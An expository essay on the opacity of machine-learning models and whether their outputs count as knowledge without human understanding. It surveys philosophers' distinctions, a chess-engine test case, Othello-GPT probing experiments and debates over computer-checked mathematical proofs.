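# Machine-learning knowledge that humans cannot fully understand: opacity, trust and the limits of explanation

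## What opacity is, and how prediction, knowledge and understanding differ

In machine learning, people supply examples and an automatic procedure finds a rule that fits them. The resulting computer programs, called models, sort particle collisions, interpret medical scans and score loan applicants. Some are right more often than the people who did the work before. Yet their builders often cannot say how a model got from a given input to a given answer. Philosophers and computer scientists call this opacity, and they call an opaque system a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot make out what happens in between.

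The debate about opacity predates the current AI boom and began in the philosophy of computer simulation. Most writers still start from the definition that Humphreys (2008) gave in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. The debate rests on questions that are not specific to computers: whether a correct answer counts as knowledge when nobody can give the reason for it, and how far people may rely on a source whose workings they cannot follow.

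### How a model is trained

Most of the models at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made up of many small ones, called units or "neurons". Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a factor called a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple threshold rule to the sum and passes the result to the units of the next layer. The weights, which nobody sets by hand, determine which function a given arrangement of units computes.

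The standard way to find a network's weights is supervised learning, which Stein and Raidl (2026) describe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Researchers collect examples paired with the right answers, such as pictures of animals with the animals' names. They fix the layout of the network and start its weights at more or less random values, so its first answers are bad. A loss function expresses the gap between each answer and the right one as a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that number. This repeats, often millions of times.

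A model with one weight can illustrate the step. The model multiplies its input by *w*, which starts at 1, and a training example pairs the input 2 with the right answer 6. The model gives 2, which is off by 4, so the squared loss, a common choice, is 16. The loss falls as *w* rises, with a slope of −16. The algorithm moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, say a twentieth, which takes *w* from 1 to 1.8. Now the model gives 3.6 and the loss is 5.76. Another step brings *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.1, and after enough steps *w* settles at 3. Nobody wrote "multiply by three" into the program. A large network is trained the same way, but with billions of weights adjusted at once, and the best value for each depends on the values of the others.

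When the loss is low enough, the researchers try the network on a test set of examples kept out of the training. They accept the network if it does well; otherwise they change the set-up and train again. The test measures whether the answers are right, and no part of the procedure requires reasons for them, which helps explain why the network produces none.

### Why seeing the numbers is not enough

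Anyone who has a trained network's file can read every weight in it. Søgaard (2024) points out in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* that each step from input to output is explicit and that one could print out all the steps. Whether the printout helps a reader depends on its size.

A simple credit score might use three weights. The lender gives half a point for every $1,000 of income, subtracts 20 points for each missed payment, adds 3 for each year at the current address, and lends to anyone who scores zero or more. An applicant with an income of $40,000, two missed payments and five years at her address gets 20 − 40 + 15 = −5, so the lender turns her down. She can see from the rule why she was refused, and that with one missed payment fewer she would have scored 15 and got the loan. The rule may be crude or unfair, but she can challenge it because she can see how it works.

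A small neural network that replaces it might take in 100 facts about her, pass them through two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 100 units each, and give one output. Each of the 100 inputs feeds each of the 100 units in the first hidden layer, which takes 10,000 multiplications. The step to the second hidden layer takes another 10,000, and the step to the output takes 100, for a total of 20,100 per applicant. A person doing one multiplication a second, without breaks or mistakes, would need more than five and a half hours. This network is tiny by present standards. A model that performs 100 billion multiplications per answer would take the same person about 3,200 years.

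The time needed to check a computation is only one source of opacity. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers a computer-aided proof that works through thousands of separate cases. In principle somebody could print the cases and check them line by line, though for some programs this would take longer than a human life. Creel argues that a second source of opacity would remain even after a complete check, because the checker still would not see how the steps work together or how much each contributed to the result. The same is true of the loan applicant's network. Someone who spent the five and a half hours would have 20,100 products on paper and the score that the computer had already given, but no line would correspond to "too many missed payments". Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point: a computer that followed every molecule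 in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature in it.

Even comparing two networks is hard, because networks that look quite different can compute the same function. Søgaard notes that the contents of a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes, and ten items can be ordered in more than 3.5 million ways.

### Opaque to whom, and when

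Humphreys defines opacity in a weaker and a stronger sense. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for judging its result. It is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

Both definitions make opacity relative to a person, and the weaker one also makes it relative to a time, so whether a model is opaque does not depend on the model alone. The blog essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony organised a large group of human calculators to produce mathematical tables during the French Revolution. Each calculator needed to understand only her own step, while a leading mathematician could survey the whole, so the same process was opaque to the calculators but transparent to him. Opacity can also change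 over time. Humphreys remarks that it would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now need a simulation. Which elements matter also depends on the reader, since a step that one mathematician needs in a proof may strike another as too trivial to write down.

"Essentially" is also a weaker term than it may seem. Humphreys means computations that are too fast and complex for any person or team to redo or follow *in practice*, and he gives little weight to what people could do in principle with unlimited time. Greif reads him the same way in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. On this reading, essential opacity reflects the real limits of a certain kind of mind, and other kinds, including a machine's, might not share them. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not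 arise from any person's limits. This seems right where information no longer exists. For example, if nobody stored the order in which a network saw its training examples, a cleverer reader would be no better off. The objection is harder to accept when the opacity comes from the sheer number of steps, because "too many" makes sense only relative to what somebody can take in.

Humphreys's definition may also fail to capture what bothers people about opacity. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, compares the complaints of working scientists to symptoms and the definition to a diagnosis. He finds the diagnosis correct for some forms of machine learning but incomplete, because part of the problem is that researchers lack informative descriptions of models at a higher level than single steps. Similarly, knowing every step of the arithmetic above would still leave the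 question open. His earlier *Opacity thought through* (2021) proposed that a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

In a widely used 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). A company or a state may keep the system secret, a person may lack the technical training to read it, or the scale and form of the method may defeat even a trained person with full access. Disclosure ends secrecy, and a programming course may deal with lack of training, but neither does much about scale, so it matters which source is responsible. For example, Doboszewski and Elder class COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates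 that it is not too complex to follow.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who does not know the reasons for a system's decision. With "shallow" opacity, a bank's customer does not know why the system turned them down, although the bank could find out. With "standard" opacity, the experts do not know either. With "deep" opacity, the experts cannot know, however hard they try, which is close to Humphreys's essential opacity applied to experts.

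Creel leaves secrecy and lack of skill aside and looks at what a skilled insider might still be missing. She separates three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out. Climate models often lack it, because programmers have patched them over the years with fixes that work for no principled reason.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries the algorithm out. Two standard software packages in cosmology contained integration errors that nobody had noticed until scientists compared their results.
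- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no study of the code will reveal it.

A person can have any of these without the others. Neural networks are an unusual case because they involve two algorithms. Engineers know the learning algorithm exactly, because they wrote it, but they do not know the procedure that training produced, which approves or rejects the loan. Creel finds that functional transparency is missing for this second algorithm.

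### Opacity of predictions and opacity of learning

Philosophers have recently begun to distinguish the opacity of a trained model from the opacity of its training. Stein and Raidl use *prediction opacity* to mean that people do not know which patterns in the world a trained network encodes, and *learning opacity* to mean that they do not understand how its weights develop during training. Søgaard similarly calls a network *inference-opaque* if experts cannot tell, on inspection, why it gives the outputs it does, and *training-opaque* if they cannot tell how the training data led to its weights.

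Søgaard then asks which property of neural networks makes them opaque. Other writers have proposed five: networks are big; they calculate with continuous quantities, where older programs used yes and no; their outputs do not change in proportion to their inputs (nonlinearity); their inner variables stand for nothing in particular; and they train on small batches of data in some order. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a short flowchart of if-then questions, and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

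Nonlinearity alone does not produce inference-opacity. Consider a rule that turns any number *x* above 30 into 3*x* + 4 and leaves the rest alone, followed by a rule that multiplies any result above 15 by 4 and adds 3. It takes a minute to work out that numbers up to 15 stay as they are, those above 15 and up to 30 become 4*x* + 3, and those above 30 become 12*x* + 19. Nobody can follow a long chain of such rules, but that is because of its length. For much the same reason, continuous quantities and inner variables without a plain meaning are not enough on their own either. Size is enough on its own, since nobody can follow a flowchart with a million nested questions, even though each question is simple.

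Training-opacity arises when a model is trained in batches and the result depends on their order. Even a network with only two weights would have it if a million examples had adjusted those weights in a random order that nobody recorded. Large size does not by itself cause training-opacity, since in some very large models each number is a simple statistic of the training data that anyone can recompute.

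Søgaard admits having no proof that size is the only cause of inference-opacity, but offers the bold hypothesis that no small model has it. If that is right, some popular remedies look weak. For example, researchers can often delete 95% of a model's weights with little loss of accuracy, but a model that started with a million weights would still have 50,000.

Stein and Raidl go further on learning, treating training as physicists treat the weather, as a system whose state (the weights) changes by a fixed rule in an environment (the training data). Such systems contain feedback, and small differences in where they start can lead to very different results. Stein and Raidl find both features in network training, along with sensitivity to the data. Designers who can watch every weight throughout training still see effects they did not expect, such as networks that fit the noise in their training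 data and yet do well on new cases. Because feedback and sensitivity are part of how networks learn, nobody can remove them without changing the method, and Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

Søgaard sounds more hopeful here, and holds that anyone with the full training history has access to what led a network to its weights. The two claims conflict less than they appear to. A complete record would show which examples moved which weight, but it would not by itself explain why training of this kind behaves as it does. By Søgaard's own estimate, the number of interactions to summarise also grows with the number of batches times the square of the number of weights.

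He also compares the network's opacity with a human's. If a doctor, Mary, has only seen sleep apnea in patients with bushy eyebrows and diagnoses the next bushy-browed patient with it, she may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her. Reports from introspection are unreliable, and nobody can print out her brain's computations or replay her career. In this respect the network is less opaque than Mary. This is a good argument against demanding a full causal account from machines, since no human can supply one. But as Müller observes, people mostly ask a doctor for a justification, and only to an extent that fits the stakes. Mary can point to the patient's shallow breathing, and a colleague can judge whether that supports the diagnosis without knowing what caused her to make it.

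### Three things a person may fail to understand

"Nobody understands it" can refer to three different objects, and arguments about opacity go wrong when they slide from one to another.

One is the model's computation: how it gets from input to output. Everything so far has concerned this, including its origin in training.

People may also fail to understand the part of the world that a model is about. Creel mentions Ray Fair's political science model, which predicts that the governing party will be re-elected when the economy is strong. The correlation is fairly robust and nothing in the model is hidden, but it does not explain why voters behave this way. Conversely, an opaque model can help people understand the world. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze's work on cosmologists who use machine learning alongside conventional simulations. Machine learning helps them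 understand the universe because the simulations already build in the relevant physics. Sullivan, in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes internal opacity from external opacity, which concerns the model's fit with the phenomenon. Greif adds that the two often occur together but do not have to, so looking inside a model may not reveal what it represents.

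The output itself can also be opaque when it is too long to survey. A loan score is a single number, but a proof can have more steps than anyone will ever read. How the machine found the proof hardly matters if every step is valid. The full justification is written down, but it is too long for a person to follow, as in the computer-aided proof with thousands of cases that Creel considers.

### Prediction, explanation, understanding, knowledge

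A *prediction* is a statement about a case, made without seeing the answer. It can be about the present, as in "this scan shows a tumour". An *explanation* is an account of why something happened or is true. *Understanding* is a grasp of how the parts of a matter depend on each other. People show it by explaining the matter, answering what-if questions about it and applying it to new cases. The woman with the three-weight credit score showed understanding when she worked out what difference one fewer missed payment would have made. *Knowledge* is at least a true belief that is not a lucky guess. Philosophers disagree about what rules out luck. Some say the belief must come from a reliable source, and others say the knower must be able to give reasons for it.

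In ordinary life, people can predict something without understanding it, understand it without being able to predict it, or know that it is true without understanding why. Harbour pilots relied on tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. Geologists can explain an earthquake but cannot predict the day of the next one. A schoolchild can know from a good teacher that there are infinitely many primes, perhaps with no idea why.

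Opaque models bring such gaps into hospitals, courts and laboratories, and views on them fall roughly into five camps. Some hold that machines already have, or at least produce, knowledge that no person can follow. Others reply that there is no knowledge until some human understands, and that a correct output alone is only an instrument reading. Computational reliabilists hold that evidence of an opaque method's reliability is enough to justify trust in it, even if no one understands its inner workings. A fourth camp wants important decisions to rely on interpretable models, which are simple enough in form for a person to follow how they reach each output. Finally, some researchers think people can overcome opacity with work, by extracting what a model has learned and teaching it to each other.

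## The view that machines hold knowledge people cannot follow

David Weinberger, an American technology writer, gave this view its best-known form in April 2017. In *Alien knowledge* (2017), the blog post that introduced his long essay on the subject, he observes that people increasingly rely on machines that build their own models and draw conclusions from them. These models are often beyond human comprehension, and in some situations they are more accurate than people. According to Weinberger, Western thinkers had thought that knowledge meant finding a simple order beneath the chaos. If the best results now come from models that do not simplify, he writes, "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it."

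The argument for this view is hard to dismiss. People ordinarily credit knowledge to whoever is consistently right, and not by accident. Suppose that a model predicts how patients will respond to a drug better than any specialist does, but its computation cannot be summarized briefly enough for a person to understand. Anyone who says that the specialist knows how a patient will respond and the model does not must point to something other than accuracy that the specialist has and the model lacks.

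Weinberger's book *Everyday Chaos* made roughly this claim. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, introducing an extract as *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), says that people must give up their insistence on always understanding how things happen. Weinberger went further in *Our world is a black box*, an essay published in the magazine Aeon in 2021. It compares two attitudes to models that nobody understands. One treats inexplicability as a drawback that people put up with for the sake of useful predictions, while the other, which Weinberger favours, treats it as "not a drawback but a truth". In his view, the models work because they relate more and finer details than any human theory can hold, so their success is a sign that the world itself is too detailed for human laws.

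He accepts that there are laws. Anyone who knows a coin's mass, the height of the drop and the laws of gravity and air resistance can calculate, closely enough for most purposes, when the coin will land. An exact answer would also have to account for the pigeons stirring up the air and the pull of distant stars. A trained model generalises too, or it would fail on every new case. But its generalisations may hold only when fifty other factors have particular values, and people can usually apply them only by running the model.

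In *Dust Rising*, a blog post about the Aeon essay, Weinberger admits he has little sense of whether he got the words or the ideas right. One weak point is his premise that machine learning does without human generalisations. He says a system mastered Go without anyone telling it the rules, but AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, used the rules to look ahead from each position. The philosopher of science Andrews criticises the wider assumption as the "theory-free ideal", the hope that a method can work without domain knowledge or any prior concepts of what it studies. A model trained on medical records, for example, starts from columns headed "blood pressure" and "prior diseases", concepts that draw on centuries of medicine.

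### Knowledge without a knower

The idea that knowledge can exist outside anybody's head is older than machine learning. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, separates the world of physical things and the world of mental states from a "third world", which holds the contents of theories, problems and arguments. Nobody has to believe something for it to be knowledge in this third sense. In Popper's example, a computer prints books of logarithms, libraries shelve them, and nobody ever looks at most of the figures. Each figure is still a mathematical truth, and Popper counts it as knowledge.

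Popper adds, though, that a book belongs to the third world only if somebody could in principle decipher it, even if nobody ever does. The reader need not be human, since visitors from space would do. Popper's view therefore only partly supports Weinberger's. It shows how there could be knowledge that no one *has* followed, but a person can look up any single logarithm and check it, whereas a single weight in a neural network is not a statement that anyone could check.

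In *Encapsulating Knowledge* (1998), the philosopher Davis Baird rejects the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and argues that scientific instruments are themselves expressions of knowledge. His example is the direct-reading spectrometer, which measures how much of each chemical element a sample contains. Each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. Analysts used to photograph this light as a series of lines, measure how dark each line was and calculate the amounts. The spectrometer has detectors where the lines fall and shows the amounts on a dial. The arrangement of its parts now holds what the analyst knew. In *Thing Knowledge* (2002), Baird puts the things people make "on a par with the words we speak" as bearers of knowledge, and argues that working reliably does for an instrument much of what truth does for a sentence. A trained network fits this description well,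 except that nobody chose its weights, whereas the spectrometer's designers could explain the position of each detector.

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), Humphreys, whose definition of opacity opened this subject, compares computers to scientific instruments. A telescope extends the senses, and astronomers accept its findings as knowledge even though the naked eye cannot confirm them. He argues that computation extends mathematical ability in a similar way, so human abilities are no longer the final standard of correctness in science. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, traces this idea through Humphreys's later work. Humphreys held that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise", and he eventually wrote of "machine knowledge". For now, people and machines do science together, and people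 must translate what the machine produces into their own terms. This translation can fail with neural networks, because many units share in representing one feature, each unit helps represent many features, and humans may be unable to interpret some features at all.

Ratti thinks this overstates how far people have moved from the centre. In cancer genomics, biologists cannot use a large model to explain the mechanism of a tumour's growth. But if they only want to sort tumours into molecular types, they can check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and decide how to weigh a missed tumour against a false alarm. These points are fair, but they concern people's control over the model. The view requires only that a model could contain something nobody can follow, and that could be true even of a model that people commissioned, trained and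 tested. Ratti also thinks that biologists who prize explanations of mechanism may drift towards classification because the models are good at it. In a related complaint, the philosopher Paul Thagard's review of *Extending Ourselves* suspects that Humphreys underrates explanation relative to prediction even in physics, where people still want to know why the planets go round the sun.

### A chess engine under three theories of knowledge

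Whether a machine can know something depends on what knowledge is, and a chess engine is a useful test case because the facts are not in dispute. An engine given an endgame with seven pieces on the board generates the possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions with a trained neural network, and works backwards on the assumption that each side picks its best move. In this example, it calculates that White is winning. It is right, although strong players had thought the game a draw. The result can be checked independently against tablebases, which the engine has no access to. These are databases in which programmers have stored the computed result of every position with up to seven pieces under perfect play. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters can make little sense of long stretches of them.

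The traditional theory defines knowledge as justified true belief. To know that White is winning, a player must believe it, be right, and have good reason to believe it. The engine's verdict is true, but it is doubtful that the engine believes it, since belief is usually thought to be a state of mind and the engine has a number in memory. Justification is also a problem if, as many philosophers hold, the believer must have access to the reasons. The engine can print the moves it expects, and if the search covers every reply and always ends in checkmate, the printout is a proof. More often, the line stops after twenty or thirty moves at a position that the network scored highly, and the verdict then depends on a score for which the engine can print no reason.

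Many philosophers gave up the traditional definition of knowledge after Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can be true by luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the one minute when it happens to be right has a reason for her belief about the time, and the belief is true, but she does not know the time. According to **reliabilism**, a true belief is knowledge if it was produced by a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer can say nothing about that process. The engine meets this standard of reliability, since its verdicts are nearly always right when testers compare thousands of them with the tablebases. The only remaining question is whether the engine has beliefs. A reliabilist who counts any internal state that represents the position and guides the output as a belief will say that the engine knows White is winning, while one who thinks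 belief requires a mind will call the engine a good instrument, like a thermometer.

Reliabilists also have to specify which kinds of position the engine judges reliably. In chess, a fortress is a position in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. Fortresses are draws, but engines have often scored them as wins. An engine might be right about 99 endgames in 100 and wrong about most fortresses, so whether its process counts as reliable depends on the class of positions considered, and reliabilism includes no rule for choosing the class.

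A third group of philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, treats knowledge as **success through ability**. On this view, to know something is to be right *because* of one's competence. In Sosa's example, an archer's skilful shot can still hit the target by luck, if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The engine's verdict is not a fluke, and one can test this by mirroring the board from left to right, or by swapping the colours and turning it round. The result of the endgame stays the same in substance, so a competent engine should give the matching verdict. It is harder to say whose competence this is. One could credit the programmers, as one credits a watchmaker for a good watch, but they could not have judged the position themselves, and teachers do not get the credit for everything their pupils later work out. The engine has an ability if that means only a stable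 tendency to get things right, but not if an ability must belong to an agent that is trying to get things right.

So the engine most easily counts as having knowledge under reliabilism, but only if we accept a thin notion of belief. For it to count under the ability theory, we would have to accept a thin notion of agency as well.

### When a network can be said to understand

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets out to define understanding in a way that does not presuppose a human mind, and arrives at a stronger claim than reliabilists need: some networks understand things. On this account a system has "systematic understanding" of a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

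- It contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property without memorising it.
- Stable rules, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the target. In the chess engine these include the rule that turns a board into input numbers and the rule that reads a high score as "White is winning".
- The system can use the model to derive facts about the property, at least approximately.

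The bridge principles must be part of the working system. If an outside expert has to reinterpret the output each time to make it correct, the expert deserves the credit.

The ban on memorising is the condition that separates understanding from mere accuracy, and Freeborn states part of it mathematically. A system has found a pattern in some data *D* only if it has a hypothesis *H* for which

L(*H*) + L(*D* | *H*) < L(*D*),

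where L is length in bits. In words, the hypothesis plus whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than listing the data outright. A chess tablebase is close to an outright list. It never errs, but it has to hold a result for every position, so by this standard it understands next to nothing, while a network that sometimes errs may understand a good deal. Compression alone is not enough, because a system can compress the accidents of its training data. So Freeborn adds a test of robustness: the output should stay about the same when someone changes features that make no difference to the right answer.

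An experiment on remainders shows a network moving from memorising answers to using a rule. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 and 5 give 2. Following earlier work by Nanda and colleagues, Freeborn trained a small network on 60% of the 12,769 ordered pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got almost every training pair right but failed on most of the others, as a memoriser would. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose steeply to nearly 100%. Freeborn then broke the network's table of scores down into waves of different frequencies. The scores were concentrated on a few frequencies, as expected of a rule that depends only on the sum, whereas memorised answers would have spread over many.

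Most networks do less well, and Freeborn calls their usual condition "fractured understanding". The ideal in science is a theory in explicit symbols that derives many phenomena from a few deeper principles. A trained network instead tends to be a patchwork of local rules, each good in its own region, and a tiny change that carries an input across a boundary can change the answer completely. Its internal variables seldom match the natural ones of the subject, and it may rely on regularities that exist only in the training data. Much of this results from training, which adjusts the network to reduce error. A patchwork is often the easiest way to reach low error, and after that little in the training causes the network to reorganise. In the remainder experiment, a penalty on large weights caused it to do so.

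Freeborn also trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's sixteenth-century observations of Mars. The first fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky over time. It reproduced the observations and filled the gaps between them, but nothing in it corresponded to an orbit. For the second, Freeborn built in Kepler's assumption that planets move round the Sun in ellipses. It gave an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle) of 0.096, against the modern 0.093, and a period of 687 days, which is correct. Freeborn grants that these results depended largely on Kepler's assumption.

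These small experiments count against Weinberger's inference from opaque models to an inexplicable world. The rule for remainders takes one line, and anyone can draw an ellipse with two pins and a loop of string, yet a network can fit either subject with a patchwork that displays no law. A model may lack a readable law because of how people trained it, so the lack does not show that there was no law to find. Weinberger may be right about human metabolism or car pile-ups, but he would need evidence about those subjects beyond the opacity of the models.

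### Belief, reasons and a sense of one's own reliability

The most common objection is that a machine has no beliefs and so cannot have knowledge. Someone who believes that White is winning will bet on White, be surprised if Black wins, and tell a friend who asks. The engine's score affects the choice of a move and little else. Defenders reply that a state is a belief if it plays the role that beliefs play. Daniel Dennett, the best-known philosopher on this side, argued that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is the best way to predict what it will do and the pattern behind those predictions is real. Freeborn needs only the weaker claim that an internal state can be *about* a feature of the world if it varies reliably with that feature and the system makes use of the connection. The engine's states meet this condition. But Freeborn does not claim to capture the ordinary meaning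 of "understanding", and the engine's states play only part of the role of a belief. Whether that is enough seems partly a choice about how to use the word "belief". Popper's and Baird's accounts would stand even if machines had no beliefs, since neither makes knowledge depend on belief.

Others object that knowing something requires being able to say why. The reply to this objection is stronger, because people know a great deal that they cannot put into words. Freeborn mentions chess grandmasters, who rely mostly on recognising patterns and could not explain in full why a position looks won, and physicists, who catch a ball without solving an equation. If knowing required giving reasons, a toddler would not know her mother's face. However, the grandmaster differs from the engine because she can usually give a reason for a colleague to judge, like the doctor who points to shallow breathing,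 while the engine gives a score without a reason.

The most serious objection is that the engine has no understanding of its own reliability. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a man, Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature. He thinks it is 104 degrees, and he is right, but he has no idea why he thinks so or whether he should trust the thought. Many people feel that he does not *know* the temperature, although the process is perfectly reliable. The engine seems to be in no better position. The usual reply is that this demand would rule out ordinary human knowledge too. People cannot check their eyesight without using it or another sense, so if they first had to establish that their sources were reliable, they could never start. Some engines also give odds, and testers can check whether White really wins about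 80% of the positions scored at 80%. Weinberger's Aeon essay treats this as a strength, because a true statement of probability correctly predicts how often it will be wrong.

That answers general scepticism better than it answers the worry about machines. Odds that are right on average for familiar positions may be badly wrong for unfamiliar ones, and a drawn fortress can get the same high score as a real win. A good player facing an unfamiliar position may notice that she doesn't understand it and slow down. Designers can train a system to warn when a position is unfamiliar, but that warning is another output, and someone has to test how reliable it is on unfamiliar positions too.

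### What a language model states and what it encodes

Unlike a chess engine, which produces moves and scores, a language model produces sentences that people can easily take as a report of what the model knows. Freeborn largely leaves language models aside because they combine two questions: whether a model has grasped the structure of language, and whether that gives it any grasp of the world the language describes.

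Othello-GPT, a network of the same general type as a chatbot, shows that a network can hold information that it does not state in its output. Othello is a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Li and colleagues, whose work Freeborn discusses at length, trained the network only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any image of the board. It learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, even when the researchers left large parts of the possible games out of its training data. They then trained a "probe", a small separate model, to work out the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers, and it was wrong only about 2% of the time. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network.

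A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. So the researchers altered the network's internal numbers until the probe gave a different board, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it. The network therefore encodes the board and uses it to help predict moves. But Othello-GPT cannot state any of this, because its vocabulary consists only of the squares where a player can place a disc.

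A chatbot can correctly recite the schoolbook method for adding long numbers, which appears many times in its training text, without following that method itself. Freeborn reports that when Nikankin and colleagues examined how language models do sums, they found that the models used a collection of rough tricks that each work for some numbers, rather than memorised answers or the true rule.

The kind of knowledge Weinberger had in mind would lie in a model's internal numbers, so the model's sentences are poor evidence for or against it. People may sometimes be unable to follow those numbers only because nobody has yet found the right description of them. Li and colleagues looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT and needed a fairly complicated probe to find them. Nanda later looked instead for the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent ("mine" and "theirs"), and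 could recover the board with a much simpler probe.

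## The view that there is no knowledge without human understanding

Researchers who look for knowledge in a network's internal numbers assume that a network can store knowledge. Others start from inquiry, which people undertake to make sense of something. On their view, a correct answer that nobody understands may be useful, like a reading on a dial, but the inquiry is unfinished until somebody can explain why the answer is correct.

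Mathematics provides the strongest case for this view. A doctor who complains that a diagnostic model gives no reasons may only be worried that it is wrong, and more testing might reassure her. Mathematicians have little reason to worry about errors when a computer can check every step of a proof. If they accept that a theorem is true and still feel that something is missing, they must want something other than reliability.

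### Two notions of proof

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question was whether the equations can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down, and the answer was yes. OpenAI released a manuscript and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. In a blog post, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede replied that the result was an answer but perhaps not a solution.

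De Toffoli and Duede distinguish two notions of proof. A proof in the logical sense is a chain of valid deductions that a machine can check without understanding any of it. The Lean file meets this standard, and they count it as an important contribution because it makes the result certain. A proof in the intelligible sense consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other, connect with what they already know and use to make further progress.

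In the past the two senses of proof usually went together, because nobody could construct a very complicated chain of deductions without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. An AI system can produce the chain when no person has had the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a genuine solution must be a proof in both senses. They add that a grand idea with gaps in the argument can hold mathematicians up just as badly as a formal proof that nobody can read. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, seems to agree that certainty is not enough, since its description of the problem says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

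A small theorem that Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, uses as an example shows what checking can leave out. If two numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For instance, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². School algebra proves the general rule in one line:

(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and check that they match, but the formula seems unmotivated. Another proof uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The "norm" of such a number is *a*² + *b*², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Every sum of two squares is the norm of such a number, so the product of two sums of two squares is the norm of a third such number and therefore also a sum of two squares.

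A reader who has followed this second proof can extend it to numbers of the form *a*² + 2*b*² by replacing *i* with a square root of −2. The numbers 3 and 11 both have this form, and so does their product, 33, which is 5² + 2 × 2². The reader also has reason to be cautious about sums of three squares, because no matching number system exists for them. For example, 3 and 5 are both sums of three squares (counting 0 as a square), but their product, 15, is not.

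The example is also a problem for De Toffoli and Duede. Both proofs are valid and anyone with some algebra can read them, yet one is more intelligible than the other. Intelligibility comes in degrees, so anyone who makes it a condition of a solution has to say how much is enough, and for whom. A readable manuscript beside the Lean file doesn't automatically meet the condition either. DeDeo and Duede (2026) argue in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that a formal derivation justifies an informal proof only if it adequately represents that proof. The computer might have checked a different argument from the one in the manuscript.

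### What mathematicians want from a proof

This dissatisfaction is older than modern AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a large computation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that the controversy over their proof arose because people wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He compared these people to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they did not really want the list.

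Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, and students were hearing that he was "cleaning it out". He thought good questions remained, but his papers recorded his conclusions without the background he had in his head, so newcomers found the proofs hard to learn. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he circulated notes in which he tried to convey how he thought, and the mailing list grew to about 1,200 people.

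The story fits the view well, but Thurston also mentioned a more mundane cause, that mathematicians need credit for theorems. If he was proving the best ones, less credit remained for others, and they might have left the field even if his papers had been easy to read. Jaffe and Quinn, whose 1993 article had used some of Thurston's work as a cautionary tale about incomplete proofs, warned in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of such extraordinary power should not generalise from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, object to the common habit of drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, since surveys and testimony show that mathematicians' opinions about proof are diverse and unstable.

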